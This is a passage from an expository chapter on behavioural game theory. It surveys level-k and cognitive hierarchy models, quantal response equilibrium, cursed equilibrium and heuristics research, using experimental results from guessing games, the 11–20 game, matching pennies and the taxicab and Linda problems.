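A level-3 player in this model thinks that everyone else is at level 2, which is an odd thing for a careful thinker to believe. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, instead let each player expect a mixture of all the lower levels. They assume that the share of people who take k steps follows the Poisson distribution,

f(k) = e^(−τ) τᵏ / k!

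where τ is the average number of steps and k! is 1 × 2 × … × k. Each level is τ/k times as common as the one below it, so high levels are rare. Camerer and colleagues justify this by the extra demand that each step makes on working memory.

A player at level k knows the relative sizes of the groups below her, but believes that nobody reasons as far as she does. Her estimate of the share of people at a lower level h is

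gₖ(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)]

If τ is 1.5, level-1 players are 1.5 times as common as level-0 players, so a level-2 player expects 40 per cent of the others to be at level 0 and 60 per cent at level 1. In a large group, she expects an average guess of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses two-thirds of that, 26.7.

| Level | Share of players | Guess, cognitive hierarchy | Guess, level-k |
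|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 26.7 | 22.2 |
| 3 | 13% | 23.9 | 14.8 |
| 4 | 5% | 22.8 | 9.9 |

With these shares, the average guess in the cognitive hierarchy model is 33.5 and the target is 22.3. Players at higher levels guess closer to the target because their beliefs about the group are more accurate. In the level-k model, extra steps of reasoning can instead lead a player to guess well below the target.

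Camerer and colleagues estimated τ in 24 sets of guessing-game results and found a median of 1.61. They suggest 1.5 as a reasonable value for other games.

Both models do badly in the two-person guessing game, where a guess of 0 can never lose. Anyone who takes at least one step of reasoning should guess 0, so with τ at 1.5 the cognitive hierarchy model predicts that 78 per cent of people will guess 0. Only 13 of Grosskopf and Nagel's 132 students did. The models limit how many steps people take, but assume that they take each step correctly.

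### Sixteen games designed to tell the rules apart

A guess of 22 in Nagel's game is only weak evidence of level-2 thinking, because other rules give the same number. Someone who rules out the dominated guesses above 66.7 and treats the rest as equally likely would expect an average of 33.3 and also guess 22.2.

Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006), in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, designed 16 games in which such rules usually give different answers. Each player has a lower limit of 100 or 300, an upper limit of 500 or 900 and a target of 0.5, 0.7, 1.3 or 1.5. She earns more the closer her guess is to her own target times her partner's guess. If she misses by e, she earns 200 − e points plus 100 − e/10 points, and neither part can fall below zero.

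In one game both players must guess between 100 and 500. The first player aims for 0.7 times her partner's guess, and her partner aims for 1.5 times hers. A level-1 first player expects her partner to guess 300 on average, so she guesses 210. At level 2 she expects her partner to guess 1.5 × 300 = 450, so she guesses 315. In equilibrium she guesses 350 and her partner guesses 500, but she needs 52 rounds of deleting dominated guesses to find this.

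The equilibrium is also very sensitive to the targets. If the second player's target were 1.4, the product of the two targets would fall from 1.05 to 0.98, and the first player's equilibrium guess would drop from 350 to 100. Her level-2 guess would fall only from 315 to 294.

Eighty-eight students in San Diego played all 16 games with changing partners and saw no results until the end. Costa-Gomes and Crawford first counted the students whose guesses exactly matched one rule's in at least seven games. They then classified all the students statistically, using their guesses and, for most students, a record of the information they had looked up.

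| Rule | Guess in the example | Exact match in 7 or more games | Final classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 210 | 20 | 29 |
| Level 2 | 315 | 12 | 14 |
| Level 3 | 220.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Delete dominated guesses once or twice, then treat the rest as equally likely | 227.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Equilibrium | 350 | 8 | 10 |
| Best response to how the students really guessed | 262 | 0 | 1 |
| None of these | – | 45 | 33 |

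The exact matches are the strongest evidence. Players had between 200 and 800 whole numbers to choose from in each game, so nobody would match the same rule's guess seven times by luck. One student made the level-1 guess in all 16 games, and two others made the level-2 guess every time. Confusion, generosity or dislike of risk are unlikely to produce these exact numbers.

Half of the students were classified at levels 1 to 3, and only 11 per cent in the equilibrium group. Even some of that group may not have reasoned as the theory assumes. The eight students who had most clearly followed equilibrium sometimes departed from it in games where level 3 gave a different answer, and they always moved towards the level-3 guess.

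The 33 unclassified students are a large exception. Costa-Gomes and Crawford looked for missing rules by testing whether one student's guesses predicted another's better than any rule on the list did. They found a few small clusters but no important missing rule, and concluded that for most of the unclassified students, it would be hard to improve on assuming that they guessed at random. The experiment also excluded people who failed a test on the rules of the game, so it probably understates how common confusion is among people in general.

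### What people looked up

For 71 of the students, the computer hid the limits and targets behind boxes. A student had to click on a box to see the number and close it before opening another. The order of clicks gives some evidence of how the student was thinking, because different rules require different information.

A level-1 player needs her own target and her partner's two limits, which she uses to find the middle of the range, but not her partner's target. A level-2 player needs her partner's target and her own limits to work out what a level-1 partner would guess. An equilibrium player has to check whether the product of the two targets is above or below 1.

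Most students' searches fitted the rule that their guesses had suggested. In a few cases the searches changed the classification, such as by moving two students from level 2 to level 1 and ruling out the last student who had seemed to be deleting dominated guesses. Another 17 students could see all the numbers throughout, and their guesses did not differ significantly from the other students' guesses, so having to click did not noticeably change how people played.

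The searches are less precise evidence than the guesses. Costa-Gomes and Crawford assumed that people who want to combine two numbers look them up consecutively. One student made nine exact level-1 guesses but usually checked his own target between looking up his partner's two limits, so the method did not classify him as level-1, although they believe he was.

The students' searches may also help to choose between the level-k and cognitive hierarchy models. In these games, cognitive hierarchy players at levels 2 and 3 both make the same guess as a level-2 player in the level-k model, so guesses cannot distinguish them from that player. According to Crawford and colleagues, a cognitive hierarchy player should look up more information than a level-k player, and the students mostly made the more limited searches.

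### The 11–20 game

The arithmetic in those games is fairly demanding. In *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, Arad and Rubinstein (2012) used a much easier game to see whether people would take more steps. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets a bonus of 20 shekels.

The obvious starting point, level 0, is to ask for 20. A level-1 player then asks for 19, a level-2 player for 18 and a level-3 player for 17. A level-1 player would also ask for 19 if she thought all ten requests were equally likely, so her request hardly depends on how we define level 0.

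The equilibrium is mixed. Asking for 20 always pays 20, because nobody can ask for 21, so every other request in the mix must also be worth 20 on average. A request for 19 is worth 19 plus 20 times the chance that the other player asks for 20, so that chance must be 5 per cent. The same calculation for 18, 17 and so on gives the rest of the mix. Arad and Rubinstein compared this mix with the requests of 108 economics students in Tel Aviv who had not studied game theory.

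| Request | Equilibrium | Students |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 6% |
| 19 | 10% | 12% |
| 18 | 15% | 30% |
| 17 | 20% | 32% |
| 16 | 25% | 6% |
| 15 | 25% | 1% |
| 11 to 14 | 0% | 13% |

About three-quarters of the students asked for 17, 18 or 19. Arad and Rubinstein had students explain their choices afterwards. Nearly all who had asked for 18 or 19, and 77 per cent of those who had asked for 17, described step-by-step undercutting. Only one student explained a choice as four steps, and many of those who had asked for less than 17 said they had guessed.

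Stopping at three steps was a good decision in this group. Given the students' requests, asking for 17 earned about 23 shekels on average, compared with 22.4 for 16 and 20.4 for 18. The results therefore can't show whether the students who asked for 17 couldn't reason any further or correctly expected that few others would.

Arad and Rubinstein also tried a version that made 20 more attractive by paying the bonus to a player who asked for 20 when the other asked for 11. They found that a more attractive starting point did not lead people to take more steps.

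### Is the choice of level 0 too flexible?

Few games have a starting point as obvious as 20. In a two-player game, every action that isn't strictly dominated is a best response to some belief. Researchers who chose level 0 after seeing the results could therefore call any such action level 1, and the model would explain nothing.

Most researchers assume that level-0 players choose every action with equal probability, but they sometimes make exceptions. Level-0 players may favour actions with eye-catching labels or, in games where players can send messages, tell the truth and believe what others say. Crawford and colleagues defend these exceptions as different forms of the same naive first reaction, but researchers still have to decide which labels are eye-catching.

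The San Diego experiment supports the assumption of equal probabilities, since the exact guesses of levels 1 to 3 depend on it. Konrad Burchardi and Stefan Penczynski tested the assumption more directly by having people play in teams of two and recording the messages in which each tried to persuade the other. In Nagel's guessing game, more than half of the players argued from some kind of level 0, and most of these started from random guesses. But they did not all share the same starting point, which the standard model assumes they do.

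Games with labelled options are more troublesome for level-k models. In hide-and-seek, one player picks one of several labelled places to hide and the other picks one to search. Crawford and Nagore Iriberri fitted a level-k model in which level 0 favours the places that stand out, and estimated that many players were at levels 3 and 4. Arad and Rubinstein point out that in Penczynski's study of players' arguments in the same game, players had no common starting point and only a few reasoned more than two steps from their own. So a level-k model can fit people's choices well even if it misdescribes how they reached them.

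Even with a fixed level 0, the model works best in games similar to the ones that inspired it. In *Robustness of Level-k Reasoning in Generalized Beauty Contest Games*, Shapiro, Shi and Zillante (2009) paid players for choosing numbers close to both an unknown number and a fraction of the other players' average choice. Each player saw two clues to the unknown number. Many players followed level-k rules when everyone saw the same clues and matching the others mattered a lot. Very few did when one of the clues was private, and those who had followed a rule early on often stopped later.

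### Does a person keep the same level?

If a person's level were a stable trait, we could measure it in one game and use it to predict her choices in another. Sotiris Georganas, Paul J. Healy and Roberto Weber tested this by giving the same people some of Costa-Gomes and Crawford's guessing games and a set of new games about undercutting an opponent. According to Crawford and colleagues, a 2010 version of the study found support for the model within each set but only a moderate correlation between a person's levels in the two. The version published in 2015 found no correlation between the two sets.

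Crawford and colleagues suspect that the correlation was low partly because Georganas and colleagues simplified the instructions and left out the test of understanding. This could well matter, since people who misread the rules of one game may look like level 0 or level 1 in that game but not in others. But Burchardi and Penczynski also found only a weak correlation between people's levels in the guessing game and in hide-and-seek.

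Some people seem to be more consistent than others in their beliefs about opponents. Hyndman and colleagues (2022) asked people what they expected their opponents to do in a series of one-shot games. The "stayers" kept level-1 beliefs throughout, while the "movers" changed their level from game to game and tended to have higher-level beliefs.

The mix of levels in a group varies less between games than one person's level does, although it isn't constant. When Arad and Rubinstein fitted the cognitive hierarchy model to the 11–20 game, for instance, they estimated an average of 2.36 steps rather than 1.5. The models are therefore more useful for predicting how a group will behave in a new game than what one person will do.

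### Ability, incentives and beliefs

If a person's level changes from game to game, it can't simply be a fixed limit on what she can work out. In *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (2016), Larbi Alaoui and Antonio Penta instead assume that each further step of reasoning takes effort. A person continues only while the next step seems worth the effort, so she thinks further when more money is at stake. She may also act on fewer steps than she has worked out if she believes her opponent will stop early.

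Alaoui and Penta tested the model with a variant of the 11–20 game. People generally made lower requests, which correspond to higher levels of reasoning, when the bonus was larger or when they expected a more sophisticated opponent. Agranov and colleagues found a similar response to opponents' expected sophistication in the guessing game. A person's observed level is therefore often lower than the highest she could reach.

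Costa-Gomes and Crawford also tested whether people were limited by ability. They taught another 148 people one of the rules and had them play against a computer whose own rule they knew. A large majority could find the right guesses for any of the rules, including equilibrium. This suggests that most people have the basic ability, although being taught a method is much easier than thinking of it.

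The trained subjects found the level-k rules much easier than equilibrium, and equilibrium easier than deleting dominated guesses. Crawford and colleagues report that 7 of 19 people who had learned to delete dominated guesses, and had passed a test on it, later made level-2 guesses instead.

Crawford and colleagues think that people stop at low levels of reasoning mainly because they don't expect others to go higher, but they accept that the evidence is not conclusive. Beliefs about others cannot explain why most people missed the best answer in the one-player guessing game. Some people probably stop because they can't work out the next step, and others because they don't expect it to help.

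### Levels of reasoning over whole strategies

Experimenters can try to separate these cases by asking people what they believe. Miguel Costa-Gomes and Georg Weizsäcker did this in 14 one-shot games. Most people stated the beliefs of level-2 players, who expect level-1 opponents, but most of their choices were those of level-1 players. They often did not best respond to their stated beliefs, which fits poorly with the level-k model.

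Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, used choices and beliefs together to study a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. After every round there was a 75 per cent chance of another round. Applying the level-k model to each round separately would not distinguish between levels above 0, because players at all those levels would defect. Gill and Rosokha therefore applied it to plans for the whole repeated game, such as always defecting, or cooperating until the other player defects.

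The 394 Purdue University students played 25 repeated games with randomly changing partners and chose one of ten plans at the start of each game. In the first and last games they also estimated how many people would choose each plan. Level-1 players should think that all ten plans are about equally common and choose a plan that does well against that mixture. Level-2 players should expect others to choose the plans that level-1 players would choose, and respond to those.

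Gill and Rosokha counted a student as fitting one of these descriptions if the student lost no more than about 11 or 12 per cent of the best possible payoff. They chose this threshold because it put the most students in exactly one of the two levels.

| | First game | Last game |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 only | 14.7% | 7.6% |
| Level 2 only | 20.1% | 32.7% |
| Fits both | 34.5% | 25.6% |
| Fits neither | 30.7% | 34.1% |

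Students who did better on a test of abstract reasoning were more likely to be at level 2. Among those who fitted only one level, students who scored one standard deviation higher were nine percentage points more likely to be at level 2 rather than level 1. Experience had a larger effect, about 22 percentage points between the first game and the last. Several studies of simpler games have also linked cognitive ability to higher levels, although Georganas and colleagues mostly found no such link.

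Reasoning further did not always make people less cooperative. Gill and Rosokha compared first-game choices in more detail after assigning each student who fitted both levels to the closer one. When cooperation paid only slightly more than mutual defection, 84 per cent of level-2 students chose always to defect, but when it paid almost twice as much as mutual defection, none chose a plan that began with defection.

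The beliefs distinguish between players who make the same choice for different reasons. Two students might both plan always to defect, one because she thinks all ten plans are equally likely and the other because she expects everyone to defect. Gill and Rosokha place the first at level 1 and the second at level 2. But the second student is also playing a Nash equilibrium, since always defecting is a best response to itself, and their classification has no separate category for equilibrium players.

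This makes the effect of experience hard to interpret. After 24 games, a student who expects others to defect may have taken another step of reasoning, or she may have noticed that many of her partners defected. The first-game results don't have this problem, but only about a third of the students clearly fitted one level rather than the other in that game.

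## Equilibrium models that allow for mistakes

A level-k player makes the best choice given beliefs that may be wrong. A model can instead give players correct beliefs but let them make mistakes in their choices. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) proposed an equilibrium of this kind in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, three years after publishing their centipede experiment. In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), players make a mistake less often the more it lowers their expected payoff, and they correctly expect the others' mistakes.

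### How quantal response equilibrium works

The model borrows from psychology experiments in which people judge which of two lights is brighter. They are nearly always right when the difference is large and close to guessing when it is tiny. QRE treats expected payoffs like brightness. In its most common version, the logit form, a player chooses action a with probability

P(a) = e^(λU(a)) / [e^(λU(a)) + e^(λU(b)) + …]

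where U(a) is the expected payoff of action a, and the bottom line has one term for each available action. The number λ is the player's precision. With only two actions, the formula depends on how much more the first is worth than the second. If that difference is d, the player chooses the first with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−λd)).

When λ is 0, the player chooses every action equally often, whatever the payoffs. As λ rises towards infinity, the probability of choosing the best action approaches 1. If payoffs are in cents and λ is 0.03, a player chooses the better of two actions about 57 per cent of the time when it pays 10 cents more, and about 95 per cent of the time when it pays a dollar more.

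In a game, a player's expected payoffs depend on what the others do, and the others make mistakes too. A QRE is therefore a fixed point, where the formula, applied to the probabilities that players expect of each other, gives back those same probabilities. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one QRE, and that logit equilibria approach Nash equilibria as the errors vanish.

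According to Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, the errors can stand for mistakes or for influences on a player's payoff that researchers don't observe. A later section derives the logit formula from the assumption that paying attention takes effort.

### Matching pennies with mistakes

In Goeree and Holt's matching pennies game, raising Row's payoff at (Top, Left) to 320 cents led nearly all the row players to choose Top, although in Nash equilibrium only half should. Let t be the probability that Row plays Top and l the probability that Column plays Left. Top is then worth 320l − 40 cents more to Row than Bottom, and Left is worth 40 − 80t cents more to Column than Right. A logit equilibrium has to satisfy both of these equations:

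t = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(320l − 40)))

l = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(40 − 80t)))

They have no neat solution, but a computer can find the answer by trial and error.

| Precision λ | Top | Left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 74% | 45% |
| 0.03 | 85% | 30% |
| 0.05 | 82% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 71% | 15% |
| Approaching infinity (Nash) | 50% | 12.5% |
| Experiment | 96% | 16% |

The model predicts a majority for Top because Column sometimes plays Left by mistake. In Nash equilibrium, Column plays Left 12.5 per cent of the time, which leaves Row indifferent. If Column plays Left more often than that, Top has the higher expected payoff, and its advantage grows quickly because Top can earn Row 320 cents.

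The model predicts the direction of the effect but not its full size. Whatever the precision, it predicts at most about 85 per cent Top. Luck may explain part of the gap, since only 25 people played each role. If the true figures were 85 per cent for Top and 30 per cent for Left, there would be roughly a 9 per cent chance of seeing at least 24 choices of Top, and a similar chance of seeing no more than four choices of Left, but less than a 1 per cent chance of both. In the version with a payoff of 44, the model correctly predicts that less than half choose Top, but its prediction never falls below about 35 per cent, compared with 8 per cent in the experiment.

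### Mistakes that reinforce each other

In matching pennies, Column's mistakes lead Row to play Top more often, but this gives Column a stronger reason to play Right, which limits the mistakes. In the traveler's dilemma, high claims by one player encourage high claims by the other, so mistakes can push claims to the opposite end of the range from the Nash equilibrium.

Suppose the penalty is 5 cents, precision is 0.1 and a player expects her opponent to make the Nash claim of 180. She gets 180 if she claims the same and 175 if she claims anything higher. Each higher claim is therefore about 61 per cent as likely as 180. But there are 120 higher claims, so together they make up almost 99 per cent of her choices, and her average claim is about 240.

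An opponent who anticipates this will get about 185 cents from claiming 180, but about 235 from claiming 300. The opponent therefore claims more, which gives the first player a reason to raise her own claim. Claims stop rising when the gains from undercutting balance the remaining errors. In the logit equilibrium the average claim is about 281 cents, and in the experiment it was 280. The predicted average doesn't depend much on the precision λ. Halving λ lowers it to about 268, and doubling λ raises it to about 287.

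With a penalty of 180 cents, the same process never starts. Anyone who claims more than an opponent's 180 loses all 180 cents, and at a precision of 0.1 players almost never make such an expensive mistake. The model therefore has an equilibrium in which nearly everyone claims 180. This overstates how many people did, since about one person in five claimed more, but the model explains why changing the penalty moved most people from one end of the range to the other.

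I could be accused of choosing λ to suit the result, so a pricing experiment that Goeree and colleagues describe is a better test.

Two sellers each chose a price between 60 and 160. Both then sold at the lower price, but the seller who had chosen the higher price sold fewer units. Undercutting is always profitable, so the Nash price is 60 no matter how many sales the higher-priced seller loses. Prices averaged about 69 when the higher-priced seller sold a fifth as much as the other, and 121 when that seller sold four-fifths as much. The logit model predicted 78 and 128, using a precision estimated from an earlier experiment on a different game.

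Allowing for mistakes can also reverse a prediction about group size. Suppose everyone in a group benefits if at least one person volunteers, and the benefit is four times the cost of volunteering. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, people volunteer so much less in larger groups that the chance of having no volunteer rises from 12.5 per cent with three people to 22 per cent with twelve. In an experiment by Goeree, Holt and Smith, groups without a volunteer became rarer as group size increased. QRE also predicts this for large groups, because each person still has some chance of volunteering however large the group is, so with enough people somebody almost certainly will.

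### Mistakes in the centipede game

When players move in turn, we can solve for a QRE by backward induction, allowing for a mistake at every move. In the four-move centipede game, Bob moves last and gets $3.20 by taking or $1.60 by passing. Goeree and colleagues fitted a single precision to the four-move and six-move games, and at that precision Bob passes on this last move 31 per cent of the time. Passing at move 3 is worthwhile for Ann if the chance that Bob then passes is more than one in seven, so she has good reason to pass, and this makes passing attractive to Bob at move 2.

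The model predicts that players will take 16, 27, 37 and 69 per cent of the time at the four moves. The actual figures were 7, 38, 64 and 75 per cent. The model captures the rise but underestimates how often people took in the middle of the game. Goeree and colleagues had to replace the logit formula with one based on the ratio of payoffs. Payoffs double at each move, so the logit formula implies that choices become much more precise towards the end, yet a quarter of the players who reached the last move still passed.

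### Noisy introspection

QRE assumes that players know how often the others will make each mistake. People might learn this over many rounds, but it is hard to see how they would know it in a game they play once. Goeree and Holt therefore proposed a model of noisy introspection in 2004, which keeps the logit formula but drops the requirement that beliefs be correct.

Row chooses with some precision, given what she expects Column to do. She predicts Column's choice with the same formula but a lower precision, and predicts what Column expects of her with a lower precision still. After enough layers, the precision is close to zero and every action looks equally likely, so the reasoning stops.

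Suppose precision is 0.05 for a player's own choice and halves with each layer of reasoning. In the matching pennies game with the payoff of 320, the model then predicts that Row expects Column to choose Left 35 per cent of the time and so chooses Top 97 per cent of the time, while Column chooses Left only 15 per cent of the time. The predicted choices are very close to the observed 96 per cent Top and 16 per cent Left, but a model with two adjustable numbers should be able to fit two results. With the payoff of 44, the same settings give predictions of 30 per cent Top and 61 per cent Left, compared with 8 and 80 per cent in the experiment.

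Noisy introspection includes both of the other approaches as extreme cases. If a player makes no errors in her own choice and thinks the other player chooses at random, she is a level-1 player. If precision is the same at every layer of reasoning and the reasoning converges, the result is a QRE. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer connect the models in another way in *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*. They show that the cognitive hierarchy model is a special case of a model in which players can differ in precision and underestimate the precision of others.

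### Can the theory be wrong?

By the early 2000s, QRE had fitted the results of so many experiments that some economists wanted it to replace Nash equilibrium as the standard benchmark. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) asked how much evidence those fits provide for the theory. In the general form of QRE, a player adds a random error to the payoff of each action, with errors that average zero, and picks the action with the highest total. The logit formula follows if the errors are also independent and all come from one particular distribution. Haile and colleagues proved that if the errors need only average zero, QRE can match any pattern of behaviour in any finite game, provided that every action has some chance of being chosen.

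Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, show that errors averaging zero can make a player choose the worse action any percentage of the time. Suppose one action pays 1 and another pays 2, and the player picks whichever looks better after a random error is added to its payoff. The better action has no error, while the error on the worse one is +2 nine times in ten and −18 the rest of the time, which averages zero. The player then picks the worse action 90 per cent of the time. Changing the odds, and adjusting the size of the errors to keep their average at zero, produces any other percentage.

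Haile and colleagues argued that a good fit in one game is not evidence for QRE unless the researcher has restricted the errors in advance. They did not conclude that QRE was false. Researchers had almost always restricted the errors by assuming that they were independent and came from the same distribution, but this can still allow a wide range of behavior. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, it allows any rate of cooperation below one half. Many studies also estimated a new precision for each game, and Haile and colleagues cite several in which a single precision fit badly across games.

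Goeree and colleagues replied by restricting the choice probabilities directly. In their regular QRE, every action has some chance of being played, and small changes in payoffs never cause sudden jumps in these probabilities. Most of the restriction comes from two further conditions. Monotonicity requires players to choose actions with higher expected payoffs more often than actions with lower ones. Responsiveness requires a player to choose an action more often if its expected payoff rises and nothing else changes.

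These conditions rule out most outcomes in the matching pennies game with the payoff of 320. If Row played Top less than half the time, Column would do better with Left and would play it more than half the time. But Top would then be much better for Row, so she couldn't be playing it less than half the time. In the remaining outcomes, Row plays Top more than 50 per cent of the time and Column plays Left between 12.5 and 50 per cent of the time. This region covers about 19 per cent of all possible combinations, and it contains the observed result of 96 per cent Top and 16 per cent Left. The result for the 44-cent version also falls inside its region, which covers about a fifth of the possibilities.

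Goeree and colleagues also proved that, in games like this, raising Row's payoff at (Top, Left) makes Row play Top more and Column play Left less. Both happened in the experiment, whereas Nash equilibrium predicts only the fall in Left.

Regular QRE is still quite permissive. It can match the 320-cent result exactly, but the logit form then requires a precision of about 0.28 for Row and 0.045 for Column, and there is no obvious reason for people in one role to be six times as precise as those in the other. *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* narrows the predictions by adding conditions that treat players and actions alike. Responsiveness leads to testable predictions across games only if the errors don't change with the payoffs. Haile and colleagues point out that this is a strong assumption, and Goeree and colleagues themselves note that a 25-cent error is unlikely in a decision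 about pennies but common in one about hundreds of dollars.

The traveler's dilemma shows that the theory can fail. If every claim has some chance of occurring, 299 has a higher expected payoff than 300, so monotonicity implies that people will claim 299 more often. But with the low penalty, most people claimed exactly 300. No regular QRE can produce that, even though the logit version predicts the average claim almost perfectly. People probably chose 300 because it was the top of the range and a round number, which QRE doesn't account for.

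Goeree and Philippos Louis went further in 2018 with M equilibrium, which drops both the error formula and the assumption of correct beliefs. It requires only that each player more often chooses the actions she believes are better, and that her beliefs rank the actions in the same order as their true expected payoffs. She can misjudge how much better Top is, but not whether it is better. M equilibrium has no precision parameter to estimate, and it predicts a range of outcomes instead of a single point. In the matching pennies games it predicts the same range as regular QRE, and it also fails to explain the claims of 300.

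### Cursed equilibrium

Some mistakes are too systematic to treat as random errors. When several oil companies bid for a tract of land that would be worth the same to any of them, the company with the highest estimate of its value will usually win, and the highest of several estimates is probably too high. A bidder who ignores this will tend to pay too much, an error economists call the winner's curse.

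Cohen and Li (2026) report in *Cursed Rationalizability* that the winner's curse persists in the laboratory despite high stakes and moderate experience, and fades only among extremely experienced bidders. In one experiment, managers of construction firms, who bid for contracts in their work, did no better than students.

The takeover game shows the mistake in its simplest form. A buyer makes a single offer for a company. The owner knows what the company is worth to him, but the buyer knows only that this value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The company is worth 50 per cent more to the buyer than to the owner, so a sale would always create value. But if the buyer offers 60, the owner sells only when his value is 60 or less. His value then averages 30, so the company is worth an average of 45 to the buyer, who loses 15. Any other offer also loses at least a quarter of the price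 on average when the owner accepts, so the buyer should offer nothing.

Many people offer a substantial amount. Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin explained this kind of behaviour in 2005 with cursed equilibrium. A fully cursed player knows how often the others take each action and how likely each state of the world is, given her own information, but treats the two as unrelated. In the takeover game, she knows that an owner will accept an offer of 60 with 60 per cent probability. But she still values the company at 75, the average over all companies, when she should value it at 45. She therefore offers 37.5, the value of b that maximises (b/100)(75 − b).

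Players can also be partly cursed. They give weight χ to the mistaken calculation and 1 − χ to the correct one, so χ = 0 gives ordinary equilibrium. A buyer with χ = ½ offers 30.

Cursed buyers can also offer too little. If the owner's value is between 50 and 110, the best offer is 100, but a fully cursed buyer offers only 85 because she overlooks that a higher offer also attracts better companies. Charles Holt and Roger Sherman varied the range in 1994 and found that buyers offered too much in some versions and too little in others. A buyer who simply enjoyed winning would have no reason to offer too little.

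### Cursed players without equilibrium

Cursed equilibrium assumes that players have enough experience to know how often the others take each action, but have never noticed that their own reasoning loses them money. These assumptions are hard to reconcile, so Cohen and Li separate the mistake from the equilibrium assumption. Their method resembles the repeated deletion of dominated strategies. They delete every action that a cursed player would not choose under any belief about the others' remaining actions, and repeat until there are no more actions to delete. They call the remaining actions cursed rationalizable.

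In their example, conditions are good with probability ¾ and bad with probability ¼. Ann knows which they are and takes part in a project only when they are good. Bob doesn't know and has to decide whether to join. Joining pays him 1 if Ann takes part. If she stays away, joining pays him −1 in good conditions and −5 in bad ones. Staying out pays 0.

Ann stays away only when conditions are bad, so joining is worth ¾ × 1 + ¼ × (−5) = −½ to Bob, and he should stay out. If Bob is cursed, he also expects Ann to stay away a quarter of the time, but he doesn't connect her absence with bad conditions. He values joining without her at ¾ × (−1) + ¼ × (−5) = −2, and joining overall at ¾ × 1 + ¼ × (−2) = ¼, so he joins.

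A level-2 player would work out that Ann takes part only in good conditions, and would draw the correct conclusion from her absence. A cursed player joins no matter how many steps he reasons about Ann, because he predicts her behaviour correctly but draws the wrong inference from it.

In some games, dropping the equilibrium assumption does not widen the range of predicted actions. When each player wants to do more if the others do more, Cohen and Li prove that the highest and lowest surviving actions are the same as in cursed equilibrium. But in the takeover game, the basic method rules out almost nothing, because a buyer who is sure that the owner will refuse has no reason to prefer one offer to another. Cohen and Li get useful predictions by also requiring players to treat every action by the others as possible at the start. With this addition, their theory predicts the direction of Holt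 and Sherman's results, while the corresponding theory of fully rational players does not.

Holt and Sherman's buyers knew the strategy of the computer that played the owner, so they can't have been wrong about how it would behave. Cohen and Li also cite an experiment in which people bid against computer players that copied those people's own past bids. It found evidence against the idea that cursed players hold false beliefs about what others do.

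## Heuristics for individual decisions and the case for them

In the takeover game, a buyer overpays because she ignores what the owner's acceptance implies about the company. Around 1970 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began to study systematic mistakes that people make when they have no opponent to predict. They traced many of these mistakes to heuristics, simple rules for judging or choosing that ignore part of the available information. In the 1990s the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues began to argue that ignoring information can also make judgments more accurate.

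Satisficing limits how many options a person looks at, while most of the rules in this section limit what she looks up about each option.

### Heuristics as sources of error

In Kahneman and Tversky's taxicab problem, a cab is involved in a hit-and-run accident at night. In the city, 85 per cent of cabs are Green and 15 per cent are Blue. A witness identifies the cab as Blue, and in a test under similar conditions he named the right colour 80 per cent of the time. How likely is it that the cab was Blue?

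Several hundred people answered versions of this question, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that their most common answer was 0.8. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

(0.15 × 0.8) / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2) = 12/29 ≈ 0.41

If the witness saw 100 typical cabs, he would call 12 of the 15 Blue cabs Blue, but he would also call 17 of the 85 Green cabs Blue. Only 12 of the 29 cabs he called Blue would actually be Blue. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people go by the witness's reliability and neglect the base rate, which is how common each kind of cab is.

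The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* describes another of Kahneman and Tversky's problems. In it, Linda is 31, outspoken and very bright, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. About 85 per cent of people thought it more probable that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman and Tversky attributed the error to the representativeness heuristic, in which people judge probability by how well a person fits a type.

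Wording can also change what people choose. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving 600, and 72 per cent chose the certain option. When they described the same programmes by how many people would die, 78 per cent chose the gamble.

Critics have questioned whether the official answers are always correct. The figure of 12/29 depends on the assumption that Blue and Green cabs are equally likely to have such an accident. If Blue cabs caused half of these accidents, the answer would be 0.8. The figure also depends on the assumption that the witness makes errors at the same rate on the street, where most cabs are Green, as in the test, where half were. Michael Birnbaum objected in 1979 that the answer depends on a theory of how witnesses judge, which the problem doesn't include.

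Some apparent errors may come from people's experience. Many people think that three heads followed by a tail is a more likely sequence than four heads, although each has a 1 in 16 chance in four tosses. Ulrike Hahn and Paul Warren pointed out that people see only a limited number of tosses. In 20 tosses, three heads followed by a tail appears at least once about 75 per cent of the time, and four heads in a row only about 48 per cent, because runs of four heads tend to overlap. Experience could therefore lead people to think that the first sequence is more common, though three heads do not make a tail more likely on the next toss.

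Other errors shrink when experimenters present the problem differently. In one study, the share of people making the mistake about Linda fell from 77 to 27 per cent when experimenters asked how many people fit each description instead of how probable each one was. In another problem, people had to judge from a description whether someone was a lawyer or an engineer. They stopped neglecting the base rate when they drew the descriptions from an urn themselves and could see that the draw was random. These findings limit how far we can generalise from the original experiments, but they don't make the original answers right.

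### What divides the two programmes

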